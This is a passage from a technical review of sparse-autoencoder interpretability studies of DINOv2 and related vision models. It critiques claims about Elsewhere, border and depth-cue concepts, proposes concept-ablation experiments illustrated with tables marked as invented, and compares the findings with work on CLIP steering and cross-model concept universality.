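Fel and colleagues interpret an Elsewhere concept as a kind of logical statement, "not the object, but the object exists". In the abstract of the revised paper, they describe these concepts as "implementing learned negations", but in a caption in the ICLR version they mention another interpretation, that evidence for the class is spread over tokens outside the object.

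On this second reading, attention gives every token some information about the whole image, so the background tokens in a rabbit photograph also encode that there is a rabbit. No token has to represent "not a rabbit". The masking result fits both readings, because the information comes from the rabbit in both.

The spread-evidence reading doesn't by itself explain why the concept doesn't fire on the rabbit. The sparse autoencoder could be the cause. Suppose every token in a rabbit photograph contains a component r, which represents the presence of a rabbit in the image. Tokens on the rabbit also contain a component f for fur, and the other tokens contain a component g for grass. The autoencoder needs two active atoms per token if it has separate atoms for r, f and g, but only one if it has the merged atoms r + f and r + g.

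The autoencoder can use only about eight atoms per token, which encourages it to learn merged atoms. The convex-hull rule does too, because each atom has to be an average of real tokens, and real background tokens from rabbit photographs contain both r and g. The atom r + g would fire only on tokens outside the rabbit, and only when the image contains a rabbit. This is how an Elsewhere concept behaves, even though the model has not computed anything like "not" here.

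This argument isn't in the study, and shows only that a simpler explanation is possible. One way to test that explanation is to subtract from an Elsewhere atom whatever it shares with the rabbit concept and with ordinary background concepts. If the remainder still helped separate rabbit photographs from others, that would support the negation reading.

The role of these concepts in the classifier also supports the simpler explanation. A concept with a large positive importance score for the rabbit class raises the rabbit score wherever it fires, which for a linear probe is ordinary evidence for a rabbit. This conflicts with Fel and colleagues' statement that these concepts don't provide "direct positive evidence" for the class.

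Fel and colleagues suggest that spreading evidence in this way makes the classifier more robust when something hides the object. This suggestion doesn't fit well with their finding that the concept disappears along with the object. Spreading evidence could help when part of the object is still visible, but they report no test of this.

The masking result is solid evidence that Elsewhere concepts depend on the object, but the evidence so far can be explained without the stronger claim of "negation".

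### Limits of activation heat maps

Heat maps of Elsewhere concepts can mislead. The rabbit class's Elsewhere concept depends on the rabbit, even though its heat map spreads over the grass. Someone who saw the map might wrongly conclude that the classifier recognises rabbits by their surroundings, a kind of shortcut that image classifiers do sometimes learn.

The heat map correctly highlights the tokens through which the concept enters the classifier's average. It covers the step from the concept to the prediction, while RISE covers the step from the image to the concept. Checking whether a classifier relies on the background requires tracing both steps.

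Heat maps are also coarse. One activation covers a whole patch, so the map can't show whether the concept responds to an edge, a texture or a colour within that patch. Fel and colleagues warn against assuming a concept is about the tokens where it fires most strongly. They recommend combining heat maps with tests that alter the image, but don't report any such test for segmentation.

### Border concepts in segmentation

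Fel and colleagues inspected the 50 highest-scoring concepts for segmentation. The concepts' heat maps show narrow bands of activation along the edges of many different things, including limbs, animal ears, rooflines, towers and the spines of sea urchins. Fel and colleagues call these border concepts.

The border concepts also form a tight cluster on a map of the concept space. Fel and colleagues take this to suggest that DINOv2 represents object boundaries in a dedicated region of its representation space, but selecting the concepts with a single probe could by itself produce some of this clustering.

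The study is inconsistent about how many of the top concepts follow outlines:

| Place in the study | Wording |
|---|---|
| Main text, both versions | "All" of the top 50 lie along contours or spatial boundaries |
| Caption, ICLR version | "Most" of the top concepts lie along object boundaries |
| Abstract, ICLR version | Segmentation relies "exclusively" on boundary detectors |
| Abstract, revised version | Segmentation relies on boundary detectors |

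The safest reading is that most of the 50 highest-scoring concepts are border concepts. Even if all 50 were, this would not show that the probe relies exclusively on border concepts, because the 50 make up only 0.16% of the dictionary and the other concepts also contribute to the probe's scores. The revised abstract is better without the word "exclusively".

The text also gives no measure of how closely the activations follow the outlines. This matters because patches near an outline are common. On a grid of 16 by 16 patches, a square object 8 patches wide has 28 patches just inside its outline and 36 just outside, which together make up a quarter of the grid. A typical indoor scene contains many objects, so an even larger share of its patches would be near an outline.

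ADE20K comes with hand-labelled regions, so a researcher could compare the share of each concept's activation that falls on patches next to an outline with the share of all patches that are next to one. It would be important to use ADE20K images for this, because at least some of the study's examples probably come from ImageNet, where one object often fills the middle of the picture. The examples include sea urchins, which aren't among the ADE20K benchmark's 150 classes.

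Without altered images, it is also unclear whether the border concepts respond to any sharp change in brightness or only to the edges of objects. They might even depend on the kind of object, as Elsewhere concepts appear to. Painting a dark line across an empty wall would help to distinguish these possibilities, because a border concept that fired along the line would be detecting contrast and not object boundaries.

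### Why outlines rank first

Most of the area in a labelled scene lies inside things such as walls, floors and beds. An outline alone doesn't show whether it encloses a bed or a table, so the segmentation probe must also use concepts for what things are. Strangely, none of these concepts seem to reach the top 50.

Border concepts may score highly because the score favours common concepts, like the grass concept that outscored the rabbit concept earlier. Border concepts may fire in almost every image, while a bed concept fires only in images that contain a bed. Concepts for image content may matter more in total, but be spread across hundreds of concepts with modest scores.

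This explanation works best if the same border concepts fire for many kinds of object. The ears, towers and spines in the examples suggest that some border concepts are more specific, so being common would explain less of their high scores.

Another possible reason is how scores are combined across the 150 classes, which is not specified. Suppose the method adds up absolute values. If two concepts have the same mean activation, a border concept that has an alignment of 0.2 with every class scores 30 units, while a bed concept that has an alignment of 5 with the bed class alone scores 5. But the border concept raises all the class scores equally, so it could rank first without changing any label.

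Border concepts may also matter for the task itself. Interior patches are relatively easy to label because everything in them belongs to one class. A patch on an outline contains parts of two things, so a small change in its scores can decide which label it gets.

Ranking the concepts for each class using only that class's patches would help to distinguish between these explanations. If border concepts still ranked first for beds when the average covered only bed patches, the score's bias toward common concepts could not be the whole reason. Removing the border concepts and checking which labels change would be a more direct test, and a later section covers experiments of that kind.

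Distance from the camera often changes abruptly at the edge of an object, so a depth probe can use border concepts too. Fel and colleagues don't report how many of the top 50 segmentation concepts also rank high for depth. If many do, the two tasks share some of the concepts that they present as typical of segmentation.

### Three families of depth concepts

A single photograph contains no direct measurement of distance, so both people and models have to infer it from cues in the picture. Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024), in *DepthCues*, list six that people use:

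- **Elevation:** objects on the ground look closer to the horizon when they are farther away.
- **Light and shadow:** shadows indicate where objects stand and how surfaces are oriented.
- **Occlusion:** an object that partly covers another is closer.
- **Perspective:** parallel lines converge in the distance.
- **Size:** an object of known size looks smaller when it is far away.
- **Texture gradient:** the texture of a surface looks finer and denser at a distance.

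To find out which cues DINOv2's depth concepts respond to, Fel and colleagues altered images in five ways and recorded how each concept's activation changed, which gave each concept a profile of five numbers. They plotted the profiles with UMAP, saw three groups, and named them based on the manipulations that affected them and the images that activated them most.

| Family | Manipulations that affect it most | What its concepts seem to detect |
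|---|---|---|
| Projective geometry | Geometric warping, high-pass filter | Perspective lines and converging structures |
| Shadows | Median blur | Soft changes in lighting, cast shadows |
| Local frequency changes | Global blur, median blur | Sudden changes in fine detail or texture |

This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the border concepts, because it shows that changing the image changes the activations. But it doesn't identify the cues, because no manipulation changes only one cue.

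| Manipulation | Purpose | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Median blur over small areas | Suppress shadows | Removes fine texture |
| Global blur | Remove fine detail | Softens outlines and thin perspective lines |
| High-pass filter | Emphasise geometric patterns | Removes smooth shading |
| Soft edge enhancement | Keep contours | Changes the contrast of textures |
| Geometric warping | Distort perspective | Changes the position, size and shape of objects |

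The median blur is the most doubtful of the five. It replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels around it. In a smooth change of lighting with brightness values of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, the median is 30, so the middle pixel stays the same. In a row of 30, 30, 90, 30 and 30, the median is also 30, so the bright speck disappears. The filter therefore keeps soft lighting and wide shadows but removes fine texture.

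A concept that reacts strongly to a median blur most likely depends on fine detail. It could depend on shadows only if they were narrow compared with the area of the filter, which Fel and colleagues don't give. The "shadow" label must therefore rest mostly on the example images. Those images may well show shadows, but the manipulation doesn't confirm that shadows activate the concepts.

The boundaries between the families are also unclear. Fel and colleagues write in the main text of the ICLR version that "some" concepts respond to several cues, in its appendix that "many" do, and in the blog post that "most" do. If most do, the families are better understood as tendencies than as types. Each profile has only five numbers, so UMAP isn't really necessary, and clustering the profiles directly would show whether the three groups are as distinct as they look on the map.

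The number of families also depends on the choice of manipulations. None of the five manipulations targets occlusion, size or elevation, half of the human cues on the list. A concept for any of these might respond to warping and end up in the projective family, or respond to nothing and seem to have no cue. The experiment supports the claim that DINOv2's depth concepts respond to several cues, but it can't establish that they form three families.

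### How this compares with other studies of depth cues

Danier and colleagues tested 20 vision models for the six human cues, using a separate dataset and a small probe for each cue. The texture gradient probe, for example, had to predict which of two areas on a textured surface was closer to the camera. DINOv2 ranked among the top five models overall but was weak on texture gradient, where models trained on several views of the same scene did better.

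Fel and colleagues call the third family "texture-gradient cues" in the blog post but "local frequency transitions" in the paper, where they compare it with bokeh, the blurred background of a photograph with a narrow focus. A sudden change in detail, such as from a sharp subject to a blurred background, is different from a texture that gradually becomes finer. The weak result for DINOv2 makes the paper's description more plausible.

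Danier and colleagues also found that models that did well on the six cues tended to estimate depth well, but performance on the cues was only weakly linked to ImageNet accuracy. This suggests that classification skill and sensitivity to depth cues can vary independently. However, comparing 20 models doesn't show how any one of them arranges its concepts.

Successfully probing for a cue shows that a model's features contain it, but not that a depth probe uses it. Danier and colleagues partly addressed this by training DINOv2 further on the six cue tasks and then fitting a new linear depth probe. They measured the share of pixels whose predicted depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth.

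| Features given to the depth probe | Accuracy on NYU depth |
|---|---|
| Original DINOv2 | 87.78% |
| DINOv2 after extra training on cues | 87.06% |
| Both sets of features together | 88.46% |
| Original DINOv2 plus random noise | 87.56% |

The extra training helped only in combination with the original features, and then by 0.7 percentage points. This gain may be inflated, because some of the NYU images were in the training data for the size cue. On a second dataset without this overlap, disagreement with human judgements of depth fell only from 11.99% to 11.72%. Either DINOv2's features already contained most of the information in these cues, or the extra training was too small to add much.

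Fel and colleagues know that their concepts contribute to a depth probe but are unsure which cue each one represents. Each of Danier and colleagues' tasks involves a known cue, but they don't know how much a depth probe relies on it.

More recent studies disagree about which cues matter most. *Self-Supervised Perceptually Interpretable Monocular Depth Estimation* (Abidin, Dimas and Iakovidis, 2026) split photographs of road scenes into four components and trained a separate depth network on each.

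| Component | Average relative error |
|---|---|
| Fine texture | 0.126 |
| Blue-yellow colour | 0.128 |
| Red-green colour | 0.134 |
| Broad areas of light and dark | 0.139 |
| All four | 0.121 |

Of the components tested alone, fine texture did best, and broad light and dark, which would contain most large shadows, did worst. But the differences are small, and even the red-green component came fairly close to the full model. This is probably because every component preserves the layout of the scene, with the road at the bottom and the sky at the top. Abidin and colleagues caution that their components are not complete depth cues.

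By contrast, *Cue3D* (2025) reports that shading matters more than texture for models that generate a 3D object from a single image. Removing perspective from the images also made several of the models worse. Generating a 3D object is a different task from estimating the depth of a scene, so the two results needn't conflict. They suggest that the importance of a cue depends on the task and the images, and that the cues Fel and colleagues found with an indoor depth dataset might not be the main ones elsewhere.

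Separating the cues is difficult even with artificial images. *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (2026) examines nine cues in models that answer questions about pictures. In its images, perspective could be varied only by changing the ground texture, so the two cues changed together. The paper also notes that focus alone usually can't show which of two objects is closer, since a blurred object may be in front of the sharp one or behind it. If some of DINOv2's frequency concepts detect focus, a depth probe would have to combine them with other cues.

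A better design for DINOv2 would put depth cues in conflict, as *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does for the same kind of question-answering models. The paper renders scenes with two objects and controls the depth, size and vertical position of each independently, so the farther object can look bigger. It then measures size and position in the rendered image and adjusts the scene until the cues conflict as intended. A DINOv2 concept that followed apparent size even when size and depth disagreed would be a size concept. The same scenes could test elevation, which the five manipulations don't isolate.

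### Concepts tied to one kind of token

Fel and colleagues also looked for concepts that fire only on particular tokens. For each concept, they averaged its activation at each of the 261 token positions over 1.4 million images, then calculated the entropy of the result, which measures how evenly the activation is spread across positions. The entropy is about 8 bits for a concept that fires equally on all tokens, 2 bits for one that fires equally on the four register tokens and nowhere else, and 0 for one that fires only on the cls token. Most concepts have high entropy, but three groups stand out.

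**Register-only concepts.** The hundreds of concepts that fire only on register tokens seem to represent properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur, artistic style and lens distortion. Registers don't correspond to locations in the image, so a heat map can't locate these concepts, and Fel and colleagues interpret them from example images. Blurring a sharp photograph or changing its lighting would be an easy way to test these interpretations.

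Fel and colleagues count these concepts as further evidence of functional organisation. But the division is between kinds of token, not between tasks. None of the three standard probes takes the register tokens as input, so these concepts contribute nothing to any of the tasks.

Only one concept fires exclusively on the cls token, and it fires there in every image. Fel and colleagues compare it to a passport that identifies the token. If its strength is nearly constant, it adds about the same amount to a class's score for every image, so it can't help tell images apart. In that case, the useful information in the cls token must come from concepts that also fire on other tokens.

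The three always-active concepts that mark the left, right and bottom of the image fire weakly, and their heat maps look the same for any photograph. They could still matter for depth, because the bottom of an indoor photograph often shows the floor close to the camera. Fel and colleagues don't report whether any of the three is among the top concepts for depth. Blurring or filtering an image doesn't move its patches, so most of their manipulations wouldn't reveal a position concept.

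## Removing concepts and measuring the loss on each task

Claim (c) is that removing a task's concepts harms performance on that task but not on the others. The direct test is an ablation, in which a researcher deletes concepts from the model's activations and measures how well the model still performs each task. Importance scores and example images can't test the claim because they leave the activations unchanged.

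### How the test would run

For DINOv2, the experiment would have five steps:

1. Turn every token into a code with the sparse autoencoder.
2. Set the entries for one task's 100 highest-scoring concepts to zero.
3. Rebuild the tokens from the edited codes, then add back whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct in the first place.
4. Run all three frozen probes on the edited tokens.
5. Repeat with the top 100 concepts of the other two tasks.

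Because of the third step, the edit is a plain subtraction. If x is the original token, x̂ its reconstruction and x̂′ the reconstruction from the edited code, the edited token is

x′ = (x − x̂) + x̂′ = x − Σ zᵢDᵢ,

where the sum runs over the removed concepts. For classification, the edit has to cover the cls token as well as the patch tokens, since the classifier reads both.

The usual measures are accuracy for classification, root mean squared error for depth, and mean intersection over union (mIoU) for segmentation. To compute mIoU, we divide the area that both the prediction and the label assign to a class by the area that at least one of them assigns to it, then average over classes. To compare the three tasks, we can convert each result into a percentage of the possible loss, where 0% is the probe's normal performance and 100% is the performance of a probe that ignores the image and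 always gives the same answer.

The next two tables show what the results might look like. **All the numbers are invented.** The first table shows a clean division between tasks.

| Concepts removed | Classification loss | Segmentation loss | Depth loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 for classification | 40% | 3% | 2% |
| Top 100 for segmentation | 2% | 45% | 4% |
| Top 100 for depth | 3% | 5% | 38% |
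| 100 matched random concepts | 2% | 3% | 3% |

The second shows three tasks that rely on much the same concepts.

| Concepts removed | Classification loss | Segmentation loss | Depth loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 for classification | 40% | 31% | 28% |
| Top 100 for segmentation | 33% | 45% | 36% |
| Top 100 for depth | 30% | 39% | 38% |
| 100 matched random concepts | 2% | 3% | 3% |

Each task's loss from removing its own concepts is the same in both tables. Those three numbers alone can't distinguish the two cases, so specialisation has to be judged from the other six cells.

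Testing only one set size could also be misleading. Classification uses more of the dictionary than the other tasks do, so its top 100 concepts may be a small part of what it uses, and removing them might reduce performance only slightly. Plotting the losses after removing 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 concepts would avoid this problem.

### Why the random concepts need matching

Concepts reach a task's top 100 partly because they are very active, so removing them changes the tokens a lot. The average concept in the DINOv2 dictionary is active in only 8 of every 32,000 tokens. Removing 100 random concepts would therefore affect about one token in 40 and leave the rest unchanged. Removing almost any set of very active concepts would do more damage than that, whatever the concepts represent.

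For each concept removed, a fair control instead removes a different one that fires in about the same share of tokens and with about the same strength. Atoms have length 1, so a concept's strength is the length of the vector that the edit subtracts. The matching should use each task's own evaluation images, because a concept that is rare on ImageNet may be common in photographs of rooms. Repeating the control with, say, 20 random sets of matched concepts would show how much the losses vary by chance.

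Random directions are a weaker control than matched atoms from the same dictionary. Doumanoglou and colleagues use random directions in a sensitivity test called RCAV, which pushes an activation along a concept's direction, measures the change in a class's probability and compares it with the effect of pushing along random directions. In 768 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to every probe weight vector, so most atoms that a probe uses at all would have a larger effect.

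### What removal adds to the importance score

With a linear probe, a researcher could use the importance scores to calculate how much removing a concept will lower each mean output, including those of the other tasks, without running the experiment. This requires the averages to cover the same tokens and images.

Measuring the loss in performance when a concept is removed gives information that its importance score does not. Suppose a classifier gets three images right, and the correct class leads the runner-up by 5, 3 and 4 points. Concept A adds 2 points to the correct class in every image, and concept B adds 6 points in the first image and nothing in the others. Both add 2 points on average, so their importance scores are equal. Removing A shrinks the leads to 3, 1 and 2, which leaves all three answers right, but removing B turns the first lead into −1, so the classifier gets that image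 wrong.

Removing a concept can also improve performance if the concept was causing the probe to make errors. Some cells of the table could therefore be negative, which a ranking by absolute importance would not predict.

### No such table for DINOv2

Fel and colleagues don't report how well the model performs each task after concepts are removed, either in their paper or in its appendices. They did mask, blur and warp images and record how the concepts responded, but this tests the link from the image to the concept, while claim (c) is about the link from the concept to the task.

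In the last appendix on their theory of the representation space, they write, "We do not claim causal identification of concepts", and call their evidence observational. They are less cautious in the main text, where they describe "a functional partitioning of the dictionary aligned with task demands". The scores and the geometry make such a partition plausible, but whether each task could be performed without the other tasks' concepts remains untested.

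The experiment would take little compute by the standards of the field, because it uses the existing dictionary and three probes and needs no further training.

### Lesions in brains and artificial networks

The three-by-three table extends an old method from neuroscience. If damage to one brain area harms task 1 but not task 2, and damage to another harms task 2 but not task 1, researchers call the pattern a double dissociation and take it as evidence that the tasks depend on different areas. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* describes lesion analysis as possibly the most authoritative way to study how the brain is organised, but warns that single-lesion experiments can be insufficient or biased, even when they produce a double dissociation. Natural injuries are also hard to find, but researchers can remove any part of an artificial network, restore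 it and remove another.

Dobs and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to image recognition. *A tale of two lexica* describes how they trained two networks with the same architecture, one to categorise faces and the other to categorise objects, and found that each did worse than the other on the other's task. They also trained a single network on both tasks and removed its face-selective and object-selective filters (small pattern detectors inside the network). Measuring performance on both tasks after each removal gives a two-task version of the table above.

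The comparison with DINOv2 is limited because the network that Dobs and colleagues lesioned learned both tasks during training, so any division inside it could be a direct response to them. DINOv2 was trained without the classification, segmentation or depth labels, and the probes were added afterwards. If removing each task's concepts from DINOv2 mainly harmed that task, this would show that the three probes read different parts of its output. That could happen even if the model had no separate systems for producing those parts.

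### Suppressing one concept in a segmentation model

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the one needed for DINOv2, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from layer 11 of DINOv2 and a linear segmentation probe on ADE20K that reached an mIoU of 35.1. Their edit adds the reconstruction error back, as in the procedure above.

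In their main example, Stevens and colleagues selected the sandy patches of a photograph, found a feature that seemed to represent sand and suppressed it in every patch of the image. They then ran the edited activations through DINOv2's last layer and the probe. The probe relabelled the sand as "earth, ground" and "water", and the labels elsewhere hardly changed. They conclude that the features are functionally independent in practice, even though their directions aren't exactly at right angles.

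This shows that a segmentation probe can depend on a concept for a surface's material, not only on outlines. It adds to the DINOv2 study's account of segmentation as relying on boundary detectors. However, the two studies used different dictionaries, and the sand feature might rank well below the top 50 in the other dictionary.

The example is a limited test of specialisation. Stevens and colleagues chose the feature by hand, did not run a second task on the same edited activations, and do not report in the main text how the edit affected mIoU. They argue that an interactive tool has advantages over automated metrics because users can explore how features combine. Such exploration is a reasonable way to find hypotheses, but it doesn't show how often an edit leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

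They did edit a classifier, but in a different model, CLIP, which learns by matching images to their captions. When they reduced a "blue feathers" feature for a photograph of a blue jay, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage.

### Removing many concepts at once in CLIP

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 49,152 features on the layers of CLIP and set selected features to zero to stop the model relying on misleading clues.

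In one test, CLIP had to tell male from female faces in the CelebA dataset of celebrity photographs, where blond hair is a misleading clue. In another, it had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in artificial images that combine birds with land or water backgrounds. The researchers removed the features that were more active when the clue was present, one layer at a time. The table gives the results for the best layers. "Worst group" means the combination of label and clue on which the model did worst.

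| Test | Layer | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | All images, before | All images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 7 | 77.78% | 81.11% | 92.78% | 93.61% |
| Waterbirds | 2 | 22.43% | 24.61% | 68.81% | 71.95% |

The gains are modest. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA changes in steps of about 0.56 points, which suggests that the group contains 180 images. If so, the improvement is six more images classified correctly. On Waterbirds, removal left worst-group accuracy unchanged in seven of the twelve layers. Joseph and colleagues also tried a looser rule for choosing features, which allowed other groups to lose up to 4% in accuracy. This raised worst-group accuracy to 86.67% on CelebA and 36.6% on Waterbirds, but part of the larger gain depended on lower accuracy in other groups.

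Joseph and colleagues' third test is the most useful here because it also measures the effect on ordinary photographs. Writing the word "tiger" on a picture of something else can make CLIP classify it as a tiger. They removed 495 features linked to written words, about 1% of the dictionary, from the last layer. Scores on three sets of such images rose from 0.66 to 0.72, from 0.63 to 0.67 and from 0.54 to 0.79, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 percentage points.

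This result resembles one row of the three-by-three table, with a large effect on the target and a small one elsewhere. But both measurements are of classification performance, so the test shows that CLIP can lose its sensitivity to written words and still recognise objects. It doesn't test whether classification and depth estimation use different concepts.

Most other edits of this kind also aim to improve a model instead of finding which concepts each task relies on. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports that steering a larger CLIP model with sparse autoencoder features raised its accuracy on three datasets. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) trains autoencoders on several models, including DINOv2, and uses such features to steer an image generator. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses this kind of edit to reduce how often models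 describe objects that aren't in the picture. None of these uses involves comparing the losses on segmentation and depth.

### Activations outside their normal range

In any ablation, the edited tokens may be unlike those the model produces. A probe might then fail because its input is unusual, even if the removed concept was unimportant.

Setting a concept to zero is fairly mild in this respect, since nearly every concept is already at zero in nearly every token, but the result can still be odd. A token in the DINOv2 dictionary has only about eight active concepts, so removing three makes its vector much shorter and might leave a concept for fur but none for an animal. In one of the CLIP autoencoders, Joseph and colleagues found 300 to 700 active features on each patch token, so removing three would barely matter.

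Forcing a concept to a high value is riskier than removing it. To measure how well they could steer CLIP, Joseph and colleagues set one feature at a time to 150 in all patches and recorded how the model's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Of the 12,000 features they tested, 1,322 were clearly steerable. The researchers suggest that some of the others had little effect because steering pushed activations too far from their normal range.

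The matched random sets control for general damage, but not for odd combinations of concepts. Training new probes on the edited tokens would help with both, because the new probes would have seen such tokens before. A frozen probe shows which concepts the task currently relies on, while a retrained probe shows whether the remaining concepts hold the same information. If the loss is large with the frozen probe and small with the retrained one, the remaining concepts can substitute for the removed ones.

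### Redundant concepts can hide a loss

Suppose the rabbit concept adds 4 points to the rabbit class, the Elsewhere concept adds 3, and the runner-up class has 2 points. Removing the rabbit concept leaves 3 points and removing the Elsewhere concept leaves 4, so the classifier is still right either way. Removing both leaves 0, so the classifier is wrong. Testing the concepts one at a time would suggest that neither matters.

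Near-duplicate atoms cause a similar problem. If ten atoms each represent beds in a tenth of the photographs, removing one affects only a few images. This probably matters for DINOv2, since Fel and colleagues found groups of similar atoms and suggest that the model favours "structured redundancy".

Redundancy weakens both halves of claim (c). When other concepts can replace the removed ones, a task's own concepts can look unimportant, and another task can look unaffected even though it uses the removed concepts. A small loss on the other tasks is therefore convincing only if it stays small as more concepts are removed.

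To handle near-duplicates in the written-word test, Joseph and colleagues also removed every feature whose cosine similarity to an already selected feature was above 0.2. In the crowded DINOv2 dictionary, the same rule might remove concepts used for other tasks. Varying the threshold would show how much the result depends on it.

Another option is to remove the whole subspace spanned by the top 100 atoms. This would test the "functional subspace" idea more directly, but it is a much bigger edit, because it removes up to 100 of the 768 dimensions (13%) and anything else that lies in them. The control would have to be the span of 100 matched atoms, since the directions where the dictionary's atoms crowd together probably account for more of the activations than random directions do.

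### What the dictionary leaves behind

The part of each token that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct can be left out or added back. Leaving it out lowers the probes' performance before any concept is removed, so the baseline has to be their performance on the reconstructed tokens. Adding it back keeps the original baseline, but this part may still contain some of the concept. If the autoencoder gives a concept a strength of 3 where the true amount is 4, a quarter of it remains after the removal. A concept too weak to be among a token's few active entries isn't removed at all.

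Adding the remainder back will therefore tend to understate the loss. Running the experiment with and without the remainder would show whether the conclusion depends on it.

### Last layer or earlier

Removing a concept from the final output tests whether the probes use it. Each probe only takes a weighted sum of that output, so no model layers run after the edit. Removing the concept from an earlier layer also tests how the later layers use it. The loss on each task may then be smaller because attention had already copied the information to other tokens, or because later layers compute it again from other concepts.

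The best layer for removing a concept seems to vary with the concept. In the experiments on CLIP, it was layers 7 and 8 for blond hair and layer 2 for land and water backgrounds. Joseph and colleagues suggest that backgrounds, which cover much of the image, are easier to separate in early layers, before they mix with other features, and that small details are easier to separate in later layers.

If removing each task's concepts from DINOv2's last layer raised the loss only on that task, we would still not know at which layer the tasks begin to use different concepts. They might share most of their concepts in the early layers and separate only near the end. Testing this would require a dictionary for each layer and a new ranking of the concepts in each one, because the importance score is exact only when a linear probe comes directly after the edit.

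## Whether other models, dictionaries and methods show the same division

Removing concepts from DINOv2 would tell us about only one model, at one layer, using one dictionary. If the division between classification, segmentation and depth is a general property of vision models, it should also appear in models trained differently, in dictionaries retrained from a different starting point, and in methods that use no dictionary. Nobody seems to have repeated the whole analysis by Fel and colleagues on another model, but several studies cover parts of it.

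### One list of concepts for three models

Concepts from different models are hard to compare because each model has its own representation space. The first coordinate of a DINOv2 token doesn't correspond to the first coordinate of another model's token, so the cosine similarity between atoms from the two models means little. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by training one autoencoder on three models at once: DINOv2, SigLIP (trained to match images with text) and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels.

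Each model has its own encoder and its own dictionary, but all three share one list of 6,144 concepts. A training step works as follows:

1. Pick one of the models at random and encode a batch of its tokens into codes Z.
2. Use the same codes with each model's dictionary to rebuild the tokens that all three models produce for those image patches.
3. Add up the three errors, Σⱼ‖A⁽ʲ⁾ − ZD⁽ʲ⁾‖, and update the encoder and dictionary of the model picked in step 1.

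Codes from one model have to reconstruct the activations of the other two, so each entry in the code comes to represent roughly the same pattern in all three.

To find concepts that belong to one model, Thasarathan and colleagues counted how often each concept fires in each of three models and calculated the entropy of the three models' shares. They scaled the entropy so that a concept that fires equally often in all three models scores 1 and one that fires in a single model scores 0. A concept that fires equally often in two models and never in the third scores log 2 / log 3, or 0.63. The scores have one peak at 1, with more than 1,000 concepts, and another at about 0.6. Few concepts score below 0.2, which means that they fire mostly in one model.

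| Model | Examples of concepts that fire only in it | Likely source in training |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Converging perspective lines, scenes tilted to the left or right, groups of objects at different depths, uphill slopes, corners and top faces of boxes, brims of domes | Matching different crops of an image and predicting masked patches |
| SigLIP | Stars and the written word "star", musical instruments and printed notes, the letter C | Matching images to text |

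The DINOv2 examples resemble the projective-geometry concepts that Fel and colleagues found for depth estimation. They suggest that DINOv2 learns concepts a depth probe could use, and that training on labels or captions does not produce these concepts.

However, the paper shows only nine such concepts and doesn't test whether a depth probe relies on them. The concepts may also not be unique to DINOv2. The shared dictionary reconstructs 77% of the variance for DINOv2 but only about 60% for the other two models, so SigLIP could contain perspective information that the dictionary misses. Other models also did well on Danier and colleagues' tests of human depth cues, so they probably have similar information in some form.

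### Dimensions shared by 162 models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared many more models by a different route. They gave 162 models the same 22,248 photographs, covering 1,854 kinds of object, and took one vector per photograph from each model's second-to-last layer. For each model they then calculated how similar every photograph is to every other,

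Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

where zᵢ is the vector for photograph i and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Finally, they approximated this table as S ≈ WWᵀ, where W has 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a dimension, which lists how strongly each photograph expresses some property. Every model's dimensions are lists over the same photographs, so they can be compared directly, whatever the models' coordinates are.

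A dimension's universality score measures how consistently it recurs across models. Mahner and colleagues matched the dimensions of each pair of models one to one, averaged the squared cosine similarity between a dimension and its matches, and corrected for chance. The 8,100 dimensions scored between almost 0 and 0.54. Two runs of the analysis on the same model agree at about 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions are far from identical across models.

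Human raters then looked at the top photographs for 1,059 of the dimensions. They could find nothing the photographs had in common for 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal ones. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped photographs at least partly by the kind of thing they show. The less universal dimensions that made sense to the raters mostly captured visual features such as colour or texture.

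Vision models therefore seem to be most alike in how they represent kinds of object, which is the information a classifier needs. This fits the Universal SAE result, where the concepts found only in DINOv2 describe geometry rather than kinds of object. But the method was very unlikely to find concepts for segmentation or depth, because it uses one vector per photograph. A border concept varies from patch to patch within a photograph, and a single vector loses most of that variation. Mahner and colleagues got a similar ranking of the models when they repeated the analysis with photographs of cluttered scenes, but they still used one vector per photograph.

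The two studies differ on whether widely shared concepts are also the most important. Thasarathan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between how often a concept fires in all three models at once and how much it contributes to reconstruction, rising to 0.89 among concepts that often fire together. Mahner and colleagues found almost no correlation (typically 0.08 within a model) between a dimension's universality and how much the model's similarity table depends on it. The difference probably comes from the measures. A concept that fires often has more chances to fire in all three models at once and also tends to contribute more to reconstruction, so the first correlation partly reflects how often concepts fire. Neither study measures importance to a task.

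### DINOv3, SigLIP 2 and CLIP

Researchers have trained concept dictionaries on DINOv3, but for other purposes. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) comes closest to the three-task comparison. It trains linear probes for ImageNet classification, ADE20K segmentation and NYU depth on a dictionary's codes. The codes did better than the raw DINOv3 activations for classification, but only approached them for segmentation and depth. This supports the worry that a dictionary can lose more of the information needed for one task than for another. The comparison isn't exact, because the classification probe used each concept's strongest activation in the image while the other two worked patch by patch. The probes also don't show which concepts each task uses.

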